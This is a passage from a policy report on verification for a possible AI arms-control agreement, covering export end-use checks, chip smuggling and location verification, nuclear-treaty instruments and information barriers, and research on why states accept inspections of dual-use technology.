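The Inspector General's staff closely examined 157 of the Russia and Belarus checks. For 111 of them, the Bureau's case system contained no shipping records or other supporting evidence, and in seven cases the analysts could not find any documents, not even the officer's report. Supervisors therefore decided some ratings without seeing the photographs or invoices the officer had collected.

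Analysts also chose shipments in different ways. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years. Most did not mention using the Bureau's guide to priorities. They searched millions of records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

Follow-up was sometimes worse than the checks. Of the 94 cases with an unverified rating, 15 were never added to the watch list, and one was added only after 706 days. One company did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

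The auditors asked the Bureau to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check. The Bureau refused, arguing that a target would make officers rush. It added that almost 20% of the Russia and Belarus checks had produced unfavorable findings about the company, and took this as proof that the checks were effective. That rate does suggest that analysts are good at choosing what to check, but it is little help in estimating how many violations they miss.

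### Visiting China by permission

China has allowed American end-use checks only after long negotiations, and it has sometimes stopped allowing them. When the Commerce Department completed its hundredth check there, around 2000, it said the agreement to hold them had taken more than 15 years to reach. Most of those early checks were on high-performance computers, so governments have some experience inspecting computing hardware in each other's territory. The two countries later agreed on procedures for the visits, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*.

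Chinese authorities must approve each visit, which must take place within 180 days of shipment, whereas officers in other countries often have up to five years. If a computer stays in service for five years, American officials can inspect it only during about the first tenth of that time.

Before October 2022, China had not allowed a check for more than two years. The Bureau then introduced a two-stage penalty. If a foreign government blocked a check on a company for 60 days, the Bureau could add that company to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days to the Entity List. Chinese companies began contacting American officials themselves to arrange visits, according to Che in the South China Morning Post. The Bureau completed more than 130 checks in China in the following year, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024)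 reports.

In the same period, the Bureau moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. Russian companies had already lost most of their legal access to American technology, so the threat of this penalty gave Moscow little reason to cooperate. Chinese companies still had much trade to protect. The same penalty would work in an AI agreement only if the suspected party needed something the other side could withhold.

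The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, covers post-shipment checks on goods sent to China and Hong Kong. The Bureau approved 62 of them in fiscal 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The last figure amounts to about one check for every 10,000 exports:

1,786,369 ÷ 174 = 10,266

The comparison is a little unfair, since most American exports, such as farm produce, do not need this kind of check. But an approved check did not always lead to a visit. The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks approved over five years were still open, and the Bureau's managers learned of this backlog from them. Nobody had made the visit in 23 of these cases, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

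### What an officer can establish

An officer with a list of serial numbers can establish that a particular server was in a particular building on the day of the visit and, if she switches it on, that it works. She cannot tell who will have it next month, which is a weakness of other on-site inspections too. Checks on computers have a further weakness because computers can be used remotely.

A data centre in Malaysia can rent out its chips over the internet to a company in China. An officer doing an end-use check could accurately report that the chips were where the exporter said they would be and still held by the declared owner. US export rules do not generally treat renting computing power as an export. Even where a licence forbids certain customers, the officer would need the data centre's records to find out whom it had served.

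### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people over the export of 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China. In December, they announced a case in Texas involving at least $160 million worth of the more powerful H100 and H200 chips.

The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors accused three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One was a co-founder and board member.

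The alleged scheme used replica servers to deceive inspectors. According to the indictment, as described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the replicas did not work but carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and they stood in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Nuclear inspectors have long had to guard against dummy fuel assemblies, but they can test fuel for radiation. To detect a dummy server, an inspector has to start it up and preferably have the chip authenticate itself.

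Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A range that wide is evidence that the exporting government knows little about where its chips go.

### Conditions on legal sales to China

American policy on legal chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. In 2025 the Bureau restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit earlier limits, and the administration allowed sales again within months. In January 2026 the Bureau began reviewing licence applications to sell chips as powerful as the H200 to China case by case, after normally refusing them.

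Under the January rule, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export to confirm their performance. For each chip, a seller may ship to China at most half the number it has sold to American customers. The buyer must have procedures to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely, and must not use the chips for military purposes.

The first two conditions are easy to check because the evidence is in the United States. A laboratory can measure a chip, and an auditor can compare sales records. Compliance with the conditions on remote access and military use depends on what happens after delivery inside Chinese data centres, which American officers may enter only with Chinese permission. These two conditions are closer to what an AI agreement would need to verify.

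### Locating a chip by its delay

A signal cannot travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. In a location check, a trusted computer called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends back the result. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

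Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds. The signal had to go out and back, so it can have covered at most half of that distance in each direction:

5 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 500 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds:

2 × 2,600 km ÷ 200 km per ms = 26 ms

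A chip that responds in 5 milliseconds is therefore not in Shenzhen. Radio links are faster than fibre, but even light in a vacuum would need about 17 milliseconds for the round trip.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be in China or in Singapore on a congested network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an owner could also add delay by rerouting traffic. Or the owner could use private high-speed lines, which would cause a checker who assumes ordinary internet speeds to underestimate the chip's distance. A checker can avoid that error by assuming only that signals travel no faster than light, but each landmark then places the chip within a larger circle, so more landmarks are needed. The method also fails if someone takes over a landmark or extracts a chip's secret key, since a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip elsewhere.

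The cost would be small for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. But the chips can respond only once they are installed and connected to a network, so the method cannot detect theft in transit.

Engineers have tested a basic version of location verification on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing one that measures delays to its own servers. Nvidia's software is optional for customers, so it can help honest owners keep track of their chips but is much less useful against smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would oblige the Commerce Department to require location verification on exported advanced chips, without specifying the technique. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, after which it still needed votes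 in both chambers and the president's signature.

### Location, user and use

In a September 2026 study, Avellar and Grunewald compare ten verification methods that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. They group the methods by whether they verify where a chip is, who has it or how that person uses it, and rate each one.

| Method | Checks | Rated effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
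|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Low | Low |
| On-site inspection | Location | High | High |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Location | Medium | Moderate, during setup |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Moderate |
| Random requests to return a chip | Location | High | Moderate |
| Signal delay | Location | High | Low |
| Stricter customer screening | User | Medium | Low |
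| Audits of customer screening | User | Medium | Low |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Low |
| Audits of computing power sold by cloud companies | Use | Medium | Moderate |

No single method seemed good enough to them, so they recommend using signal delay for continuous checks, video to follow up on anything odd, and on-site inspections for the most worrying cases. Because the Bureau is short of staff, they would have exporters and accredited private auditors do much of the work. They also think the methods could later help monitor an international agreement on AI.

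The three methods rated high all check location, and no method for checking use is rated high, although most of the rules are ultimately about use. Governments can learn a good deal about where chips are and still know little about the models running on them. Technical methods that make chips report what they are running might narrow this gap.

Under a system of random return requests, the Bureau would pick a serial number from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to an American embassy or consulate. A chip that had gone to China would be hard to produce in time. The burden on the owner would be modest, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 chips, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. The register does not exist yet, and building it would require reports from resellers in many countries.

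### Controls on software

Export law also covers electronic and spoken transfers. Under American rules, emailing controlled software to a foreign customer can count as an export, and so can explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in an American office. Software that is freely available to anyone is mostly exempt.

The Bureau does punish illegal software exports. In July 2025 it announced a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems, an American company that had supplied chip-design software and hardware to listed Chinese organisations. Investigators can build such cases because companies that sell software have contracts, invoices and support records that they can be made to hand over, while someone who passes on a copied file may leave no records.

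The Bureau also enforces a rule on the software in cars. Kessler told Congress that, starting with the 2027 model year, American passenger cars may not contain certain software from foreign adversaries, and that several manufacturers had decided to remove such technology from the cars they sell in the United States. Carmakers and importers must declare that they comply. Their declarations resemble a claim that a drone contains only the permitted model. However, the Bureau has legal power over companies that sell cars in the United States, whereas it could not fine a foreign air force for a false declaration.

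#### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to most of the world. It also put model weights under export control for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless they had published the weights. Companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could have used an exception for many transfers.

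The control on weights never took practical effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. In its regulatory plan, the Bureau expected to formally rescind the rule by the end of September 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

The rule would have done little to keep general models out of drones. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations for each weight and each word fragment in the training text. For a model with 3 billion weights, which is small enough for a drone, and 10 trillion fragments, that comes to:

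6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³

This is about 1/550 of the rule's threshold. The exemption for published weights was sensible, since licensing cannot restrict a file that anyone can download, but it meant the rule did not cover the models that a military could obtain most easily.

#### The controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. In 2013 its members added tools for breaking into computers, partly because companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software that evades a computer's defences in order to extract data or run outside instructions. The new controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

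Security researchers objected that the definition also covered their own work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes code to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then sends the code to the manufacturer, who may be in another country. Companies also test their own networks with tools much like those attackers use. Under a broad reading, researchers might need a licence to report a flaw abroad, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague, and attackers could exploit the flaw while the researchers waited.

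The Bureau proposed American rules in May 2015 but did not put them into force after receiving more than 260 comments, mostly hostile. The United States took the issue back to the other members, and in 2017 the group exempted technology shared for reporting vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents, and narrowed the controls on software to tools for commanding and controlling an intrusion. In 2021 the Bureau issued new rules with an exception for much legitimate security work, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

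A control on general models would have the same problem. If it defined models by what they can do, it would cover those used in hospitals and universities as well as the one in the drone. Negotiators would need to write exemptions for these ordinary uses, and they probably could not take eight years to do it.

### Hardware leaves a trail, a download does not

An end-use check starts from a shipment. The officer can compare what she finds with the serial number from the exporter, the customs record of the crossing, and the address the buyer gave. If a country imported the computers for its drones, the exporting government could check them this way and might learn how many there are and how much memory they have.

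An engineer who downloads a published model creates no such file. The website may have a record of the download, but that record may not show who will use the model, and the engineer can make further copies offline. Officials have no licence to attach conditions to and no delivery address to visit. If inspectors later found the model on a drone, they would have no export record to help them trace the other copies.

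Location checks would not help much either. A drone moves, is often offline, and belongs to a military that will not want to reveal where it is. Even if the drone answered every message on time, its response times would provide no information about the model on board.

Random return requests look more promising for drones than for chips. Inspectors could choose a drone by serial number and ask to examine its computer at an agreed place, without visiting the base. But the deadline of one or two days that would catch a missing chip would also leave time to overwrite a drive. The parties would have to seal the computer at once or have an inspector collect it unannounced.

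The "unverified" rating would also be useful in an AI agreement. It lets an export control officer who cannot complete a check record that fact without accusing the company of anything, whereas a state that wants a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty in effect has to make an accusation. The company can still lose access to goods as a result of the rating. An AI agreement could similarly respond to a refused or failed inspection by suspending some agreed benefit until the inspectors had seen the drone. As the Russian companies showed, the benefit would have to be one that the suspected state still wanted.

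## The technical record: checking software and instruments that neither side trusts

Inspectors often have to rely on instruments, most of which now run software. The inspectors may suspect that an instrument supplied by the host gives false readings, while the host may suspect that one brought by the inspectors records secrets. Arms-control specialists have worked on this problem since the late 1980s, mostly with radiation detectors. They therefore have some experience of checking software that one side distrusts, but only the software in their own equipment.

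The host must be sure that a device will not reveal secrets, which specialists call certification. The inspectors must be sure that its readings are true, which is called authentication. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes either task as fairly easy alone. Doing both is harder because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. Inspectors who go last could add a hidden transmitter, while a host that goes last could make the device show a pass whatever it measures.

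### Counting neutrons outside a missile canister

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that some canisters might hold SS-20s. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through a canister wall, so the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure them from outside. A Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, notes that no other verification rule in the treaty dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons.

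The inspectors first needed to know what readings a genuine SS-25 produced. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited two Soviet bases, one for each type of missile, and took benchmark readings that their Soviet escorts confirmed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a canister passed on later visits if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise the host had to open it.

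Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the benchmark for an SS-25 was 100 counts. Any reading from 50 to 150 would pass, while three similar warheads might give about 300. A crude measurement was therefore enough to tell one warhead from three, and inspectors did not need a precise reading that might have revealed something about the warhead's design. They could also pick one canister at random and have it opened whatever the detector showed, which made it riskier to use shielding to disguise an SS-20.

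Under START, inspectors used neutron detectors to check whether an object declared non-nuclear, such as a cruise missile, contained a nuclear warhead. They supplied the detectors, and the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out how the host could check them. The host first received a sample of each model to buy or examine, and had 30 days to decide whether to allow it. When further sets arrived, the host had five days to examine them and could partly take them apart while the other side watched. The inspecting side then confirmed that they still worked and locked them in its own tamper-proof containers, in a secure room at the airport or other point of entry. At the start of an inspection, the team checked the containers for tampering, chose one set and tested it with a small radioactive source of known strength.

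The treaty even specified the arithmetic. The host's escort took two background counts at least ten metres from the object and averaged them, then did the same next to the object. The object passed if its average was no higher than this limit:

limit = background + 4 × √background

With a background of 100 counts, the limit is 140. A harmless object would exceed it by chance only about once in 30,000 measurements. The margin grows with the background, which would make a weak source easier to hide, so the escort had to find another place if the background was above 450. Inspectors could also check whether a container was blocking neutrons by having the escort put the test source inside it and comparing the count with one taken in the open.

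Neutron detectors remained in use under New START. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) records the first use of a new model in Russia. The inspectors supplied the detectors, so they could trust them, and the host could accept them because a neutron count reveals little. An instrument that identifies the plutonium in a warhead collects data that is much more sensitive.

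### Turning a secret measurement into a yes or no

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it still had its secret shape and composition. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants looked for a way to measure the plutonium without collecting secret data, but did not find one. They decided instead to let an instrument collect secret data behind an information barrier, which would show inspectors only whether the item passed.

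They agreed to test whether the item contained plutonium, whether it had less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, and whether its plutonium weighed more than an agreed minimum. A ratio that low is typical of plutonium made for weapons. If the instrument measures a ratio of 0.06, for example, the computer compares it with the limit of 0.1 and turns on a "yes" light. The inspector learns only that the ratio is below 0.1.

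This protects the secret only if the inspector can't change the limit. If she could repeat the test with a limit of 0.05 and then 0.075, each answer would halve the range of possible values, and ten answers would narrow it about a thousandfold. The operator of the Trilateral device therefore had only a few simple switches, which selected the type of measurement.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the rest of the design, which combined standard gamma-ray and neutron instruments with very simple computers. The computers had no hard drives and ran software from memory chips that nobody could rewrite. Secret data stayed in memory that was erased when the power went off. Shielded cabinets blocked stray signals, and a separate security circuit cut the power if anyone opened the system during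 a secret measurement.

The device had an open mode, in which inspectors could see all the data from unclassified samples, and a secure mode, which showed only yes or no. Inspectors could test it in open mode, but they needed to know that it would work the same way in secure mode. Volkswagen's diesel cars later showed why this matters, because their software reduced pollution when it detected an emissions test. The Trilateral designers kept the security circuit separate from the measuring equipment, which therefore received no signal indicating the mode.

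American engineers built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. Secure mode also hid diagnostic information, and the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and her co-authors suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way connection so that the host could not use it to tamper with the device. The engineers also struggled to find suitable test samples. Inspectors could examine only unclassified plutonium, which might be quite unlike the items they would eventually measure.

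The three parties' working group nevertheless concluded in 2002 that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. Shea says the initiative ended because the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it. Russian and American specialists demonstrated a later prototype in 2009. The initiative had ended without a real inspection, so the working group's confidence rested on demonstrations in which no one was trying to hide a warhead.

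A "yes" from the device would have shown only that a container held enough plutonium of the right kind. The parties had chosen not to verify that an item came from a warhead, because doing so would have exposed more secrets.

### Britain and Norway dismantle a pretend bomb

In 2007 Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together. They also staged an exercise in which Norway played a country with nuclear weapons and Britain played the inspectors. NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute that took part, describes the exercise in *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012). After a preliminary visit in December 2008, the British team returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantling of an "Odin" bomb, which contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

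The inspectors were not allowed to see inside the bomb. At agreed stages the host presented a closed container, and host staff measured it with the information barrier while the inspectors watched. The inspectors then used ordinary detectors to check that no other container leaving the area was radioactive. They put glitter in the glue on the host's seals and photographed the random patterns. Later, in their own office, they used their own software to compare new photographs with the originals and see whether anyone had replaced a seal.

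The exercise tested procedures more than equipment. The host supplied everything the inspectors used in the secure area, and the players assumed that both sides had already approved it. Some problems were more basic, such as a shortage of host escorts that sometimes gave inspectors the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

The two countries swapped roles in 2010 and held another exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. This time the host would not explain how the weapon containers were built, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether someone might fool the detector. They therefore left without a suitable plan for using the detector.

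The information barrier improved. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the device was tested on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, modified to make its results more accurate, and tested again in 2014 on internationally recognised samples. By then it could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The paper gives no error rates and describes the device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

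The team wrote its software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is a programming language that people can read fairly easily, but a program called a compiler has to translate it into the ones and zeros the device runs. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to what the machine does. The difference matters because someone could tamper with the compiler. In 1984, the American computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could add a secret entry point to a program whose readable code showed no sign of it.

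Britain and Norway also published the barrier's method, which let others look for mistakes. A Norwegian team, including staff from institutions that had worked on the device, found several. *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) reported discrepancies in how the software interpreted peaks in the gamma-ray data and said the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. It also examined how other radioactive sources could distort the barrier's result. The findings were preliminary, but they came more than a decade after work began on a device with only one main question to answer.

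### Build several and take one apart

Joint design helps both sides understand a device, but it doesn't solve the problem of who examines it last. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed making several identical copies. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Both sides design the device together.
2. The host examines all the copies and certifies them.
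3. The inspectors choose one copy at random to use and at least one more to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
4. The inspectors take their copy apart at home and compare it with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for the inspection.
6. They use it, with the host still confident that nobody has altered it.

The host has the last private look at the device that measures its secrets. If it tampers with the copies, though, it can't tell which one the inspectors will dismantle. Suppose there are ten copies and the host alters five. The chance that the inspectors use an altered copy and take home a clean one is:

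5/10 × 5/9 = 28%

No other number of altered copies gives the host a better chance. If the inspectors take three copies home, the host's best chance falls to about 13%, which it gets by altering two copies. But these figures assume that the inspectors would recognise an alteration if they saw one. A changed line of code or a slightly different chip may be hard to find, so choosing copies at random is much more useful when the hardware is simple. One research team built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the 1980s, because nobody would have hidden a switch for warhead inspections in a processor designed in the 1970s.

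The Los Alamos team acknowledged gaps in its procedure. Guarding all the copies could be cumbersome and expensive, and nobody had thoroughly studied which tests a host could allow on site. The team also assumed that both governments wanted the agreement to work, which is a large assumption when inspections are meant to catch a government that does not. Authentication is still an unsolved problem.

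### A restricted mode for chemical analysis

The chemical weapons inspectors have a simpler way to limit what they learn from a sample. Their main portable instrument separates the chemicals in the sample and breaks their molecules into fragments. The masses of the fragments form a pattern, and a program called AMDIS, from the US standards institute NIST, compares each pattern with a library of known ones. Normally the analyst can see all the patterns, which might reveal a company's secret ingredients. In "blinded" mode, the program shows only matches with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty.

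A new nerve agent would produce no match if its pattern was missing from the library, even though the treaty banned it. A false match is also a problem, because the inspectors may need the host's permission to look at the data behind it.

An AI inspectorate could build a similar library of known general models and have a program report only whether a drone's drive contained any of them, without displaying the drone's maps or mission plans. The program could most easily recognise a model by its hash, but even slight fine-tuning would change the hash, so this search would catch only careless violators.

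### What a matching hash proves

A hash is better at confirming that a permitted file is present. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the file in a drone has the same hash as the reference file, inspectors can be confident that the two are identical.

An agreement would have to name a sound hashing method and allow the parties to replace it if someone broke it. Since 2004, researchers have known how to make pairs of different files that share a hash under MD5, an older method. An owner could submit the harmless file of such a pair for testing and install the other.

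Even a reliable hash match does not prove that the reference file is harmless. Every exact copy of the British-Norwegian software would have had the right hash and the same mistakes in analysing gamma rays. Likewise, if an approved model has a hidden ability, so does every drone with a matching file. Inspectors can check that the program in a measuring device matches its source code by compiling the code themselves and comparing the results, but they can't do this with a model's weights, so they would have to test the model.

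A matching hash also does not rule out a second file, such as a small general model stored beside the approved one. Hashing the entire drive would expose the extra model, but it would also flag every new map or flight log. The parties might keep maps and logs on a separate drive, but inspectors would then need another way to search it.

Finally, the inspectors need to trust whatever calculates the hash. If the drone's own computer does it, altered software could display the correct answer without reading the file. The inspectors could require the calculation to include a fresh random number, as in a location check on a chip, but the computer could still hash a stored copy of the approved model and run a different one in flight.

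### A simple checker for a complicated drone

The devices in these trials were small, rarely changed and existed only for inspections. A drone's computer has none of these advantages. Many run Linux, whose core alone has more than 30 million lines of code, and their owners may update the software every few weeks. START gave the host 30 days to approve a new radiation detector. At that pace, inspectors would finish examining one monthly update to a drone just as the next arrived.

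The best reply is that only the device that checks the drone has to be simple. Inspectors could count the neutrons from an SS-25 without understanding its guidance system. A small reader could copy data from a drone's memory chips, calculate a hash, compare it with the approved one and show "yes" or "no". The two sides could design the reader together, build ten and take some apart to inspect them. They would need to approve a new reference hash after each software update, but the reader could stay the same for years. Researchers have also proposed dedicated checking devices for data centres.

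The reader would still depend on the data the drone supplied. Many drives contain a small computer, the controller, that determines what data they return, and an owner could program it to return the approved file to an inspector and a different one to the drone. A missile canister can be shielded, but it can't change its neutron output when it detects an inspector. The reader would have to bypass the controller and read the memory chips directly, which takes longer, may damage the drone and doesn't work if the data are encrypted with a key the inspectors don't have.

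Comparing hashes takes little computing power, but checking whether a model is narrow requires running it on many inputs. An Apple IIe came with 64 kilobytes of memory, and a 100-megabyte model is more than 1,500 times that size. A device that could run the model would need modern chips, which are much harder for either side to examine for hidden features.

There is also no agreed measurement that separates a narrow model from a general one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that past verification relied on physical measurements that experts could validate independently, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Research into how models work internally has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. This objection is strong against a device meant to show whether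 a model is dangerous, but much weaker against one that only checks whether the file in a drone is the file both sides tested. The neutron detectors and information barriers were built to answer limited questions of this second kind.

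## Comparative studies: when states have accepted inspection of dual-use technology

Even a device that reveals only the answer to one agreed question is useless if the host won't let inspectors bring it near a weapon. Governments have let inspectors into missile bases, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, but have never agreed on regular inspections of satellites or biological laboratories. Several researchers have compared these cases to find out why states accept some inspections and not others, and some have applied their findings to AI.

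### Access that catches cheats can also help an attacker

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman set out to explain why arms control is so rare. As *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises their argument, a government will sign an agreement only if it can see enough to judge whether its rival is complying. But the same access can also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the government could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst where satellites can't show whether a state is complying and inspectors would have to enter buildings that house both permitted and prohibited work.

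Suppose a government would need to visit 10 of its rival's 40 air bases each year to be confident that no drones there carry a banned model. The rival's generals think anyone who had seen more than 6 bases could plan a crippling first strike. Both governments may want the ban and intend to keep it, but no number of visits would satisfy both. If a better inspection method reduced the number needed to 4, they could agree on 4 to 6 visits.

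As Baker notes, the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first missile talks because it expected them to be used for spying. START later allowed inspections, but either side could suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. This stopped the other side from using the treaty to find those forces, but it also meant that checks could stop just when suspicion was greatest.

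### Telling military from civilian, and what else inspectors would see

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. The label "dual-use" does little to explain this difference, because almost every military technology has some civilian use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) proposes two variables to explain it instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, how its makers develop it, where and how its owners deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. An observer can tell a battleship from a cargo ship by its heavy guns and armour, but a microbe grown for a vaccine may look just like one grown for a weapon.

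Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to spread, so inspectors who come to check one item are likely to see others. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but a visit to a drone factory could expose commercial secrets, weaknesses that many drones share, and how many drones the country could build in a war.

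Low distinguishability increases the access that inspectors need, and high integration reduces the access that a host will tolerate. In the air-base example, low distinguishability would raise the inspectors' requirement above 10, and high integration would lower the host's limit below 6.

Vaynman and Volpe tested four predictions on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study has 29 cases.

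| Technology | Prediction | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best prospects for agreement | 2 | US-Soviet agreements on long-range rockets and early space technology |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
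| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Agreement possible with little or restricted inspection | 16 | Many agreements, which states checked through their own intelligence or limited visits |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | "Dead zone" with almost no prospect of agreement | 5 | No agreements except the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 illustrate the third row. They limited battleships and aircraft carriers without sending inspectors to any shipyard, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. When governments did need inspectors, they restricted the inspectors' access. The 1953 Korean armistice, for example, let inspectors count incoming weapons only at designated ports of entry.

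The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors because outside observers can't tell civilian uranium enrichment from military enrichment. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use those inspectors for industrial espionage. In the records of their talks with the United States, however, they did not mention inspections posing any military danger beyond the nuclear programme. They also thought inspections could assure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

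### Rockets became easier to check and satellites harder

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Its satellites could already find the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space rockets. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors at both military and civilian sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

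By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles had diverged. Space rockets were larger, burned liquid fuel and took off from well-known launch centres, while missiles were moving into underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, US intelligence could easily tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the US and Soviet governments agreed on limits they could check by satellite.

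American satellites had also improved, and the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers, which gave both sides more reason to agree. Vaynman and Volpe answer that analysts in the 1971 estimate credited differences between the rockets, not better cameras. That is good evidence of what the analysts thought, but these changes happened within a few years of each other, and a single case can't show how much each contributed.

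Military and civilian uses of space technology became harder to separate after the 1960s. In that decade satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence thought it would be extremely difficult for the Soviet Union to hide nuclear weapons in orbit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned these weapons from orbit but did not provide for inspecting satellites. During the 1970s, more spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and commercial satellite services spread through the economy.

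The superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 but never agreed on a ban. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. American officials struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle would not attack satellites, and they suspected that Soviet satellites might carry hidden weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might disclose too much about American military and civilian systems.

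The anti-satellite case is the most persuasive because of its contrast with missiles. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted very intrusive inspections of intermediate-range missiles, so hostility between them can't fully explain why they failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons. But the Reagan administration had other reasons to refuse a ban. It was developing its own anti-satellite missile and hoped to build defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. It may therefore have found it convenient to call a ban unverifiable.

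### How much depends on the ratings

Vaynman and Volpe took more care than most to avoid choosing convenient examples. They rated every technology that fitted their definition, looked at failed negotiations as well as treaties, and published their criteria. They explain in their appendix that they left out components such as computer chips partly because including them would have made their theory look stronger than it is.

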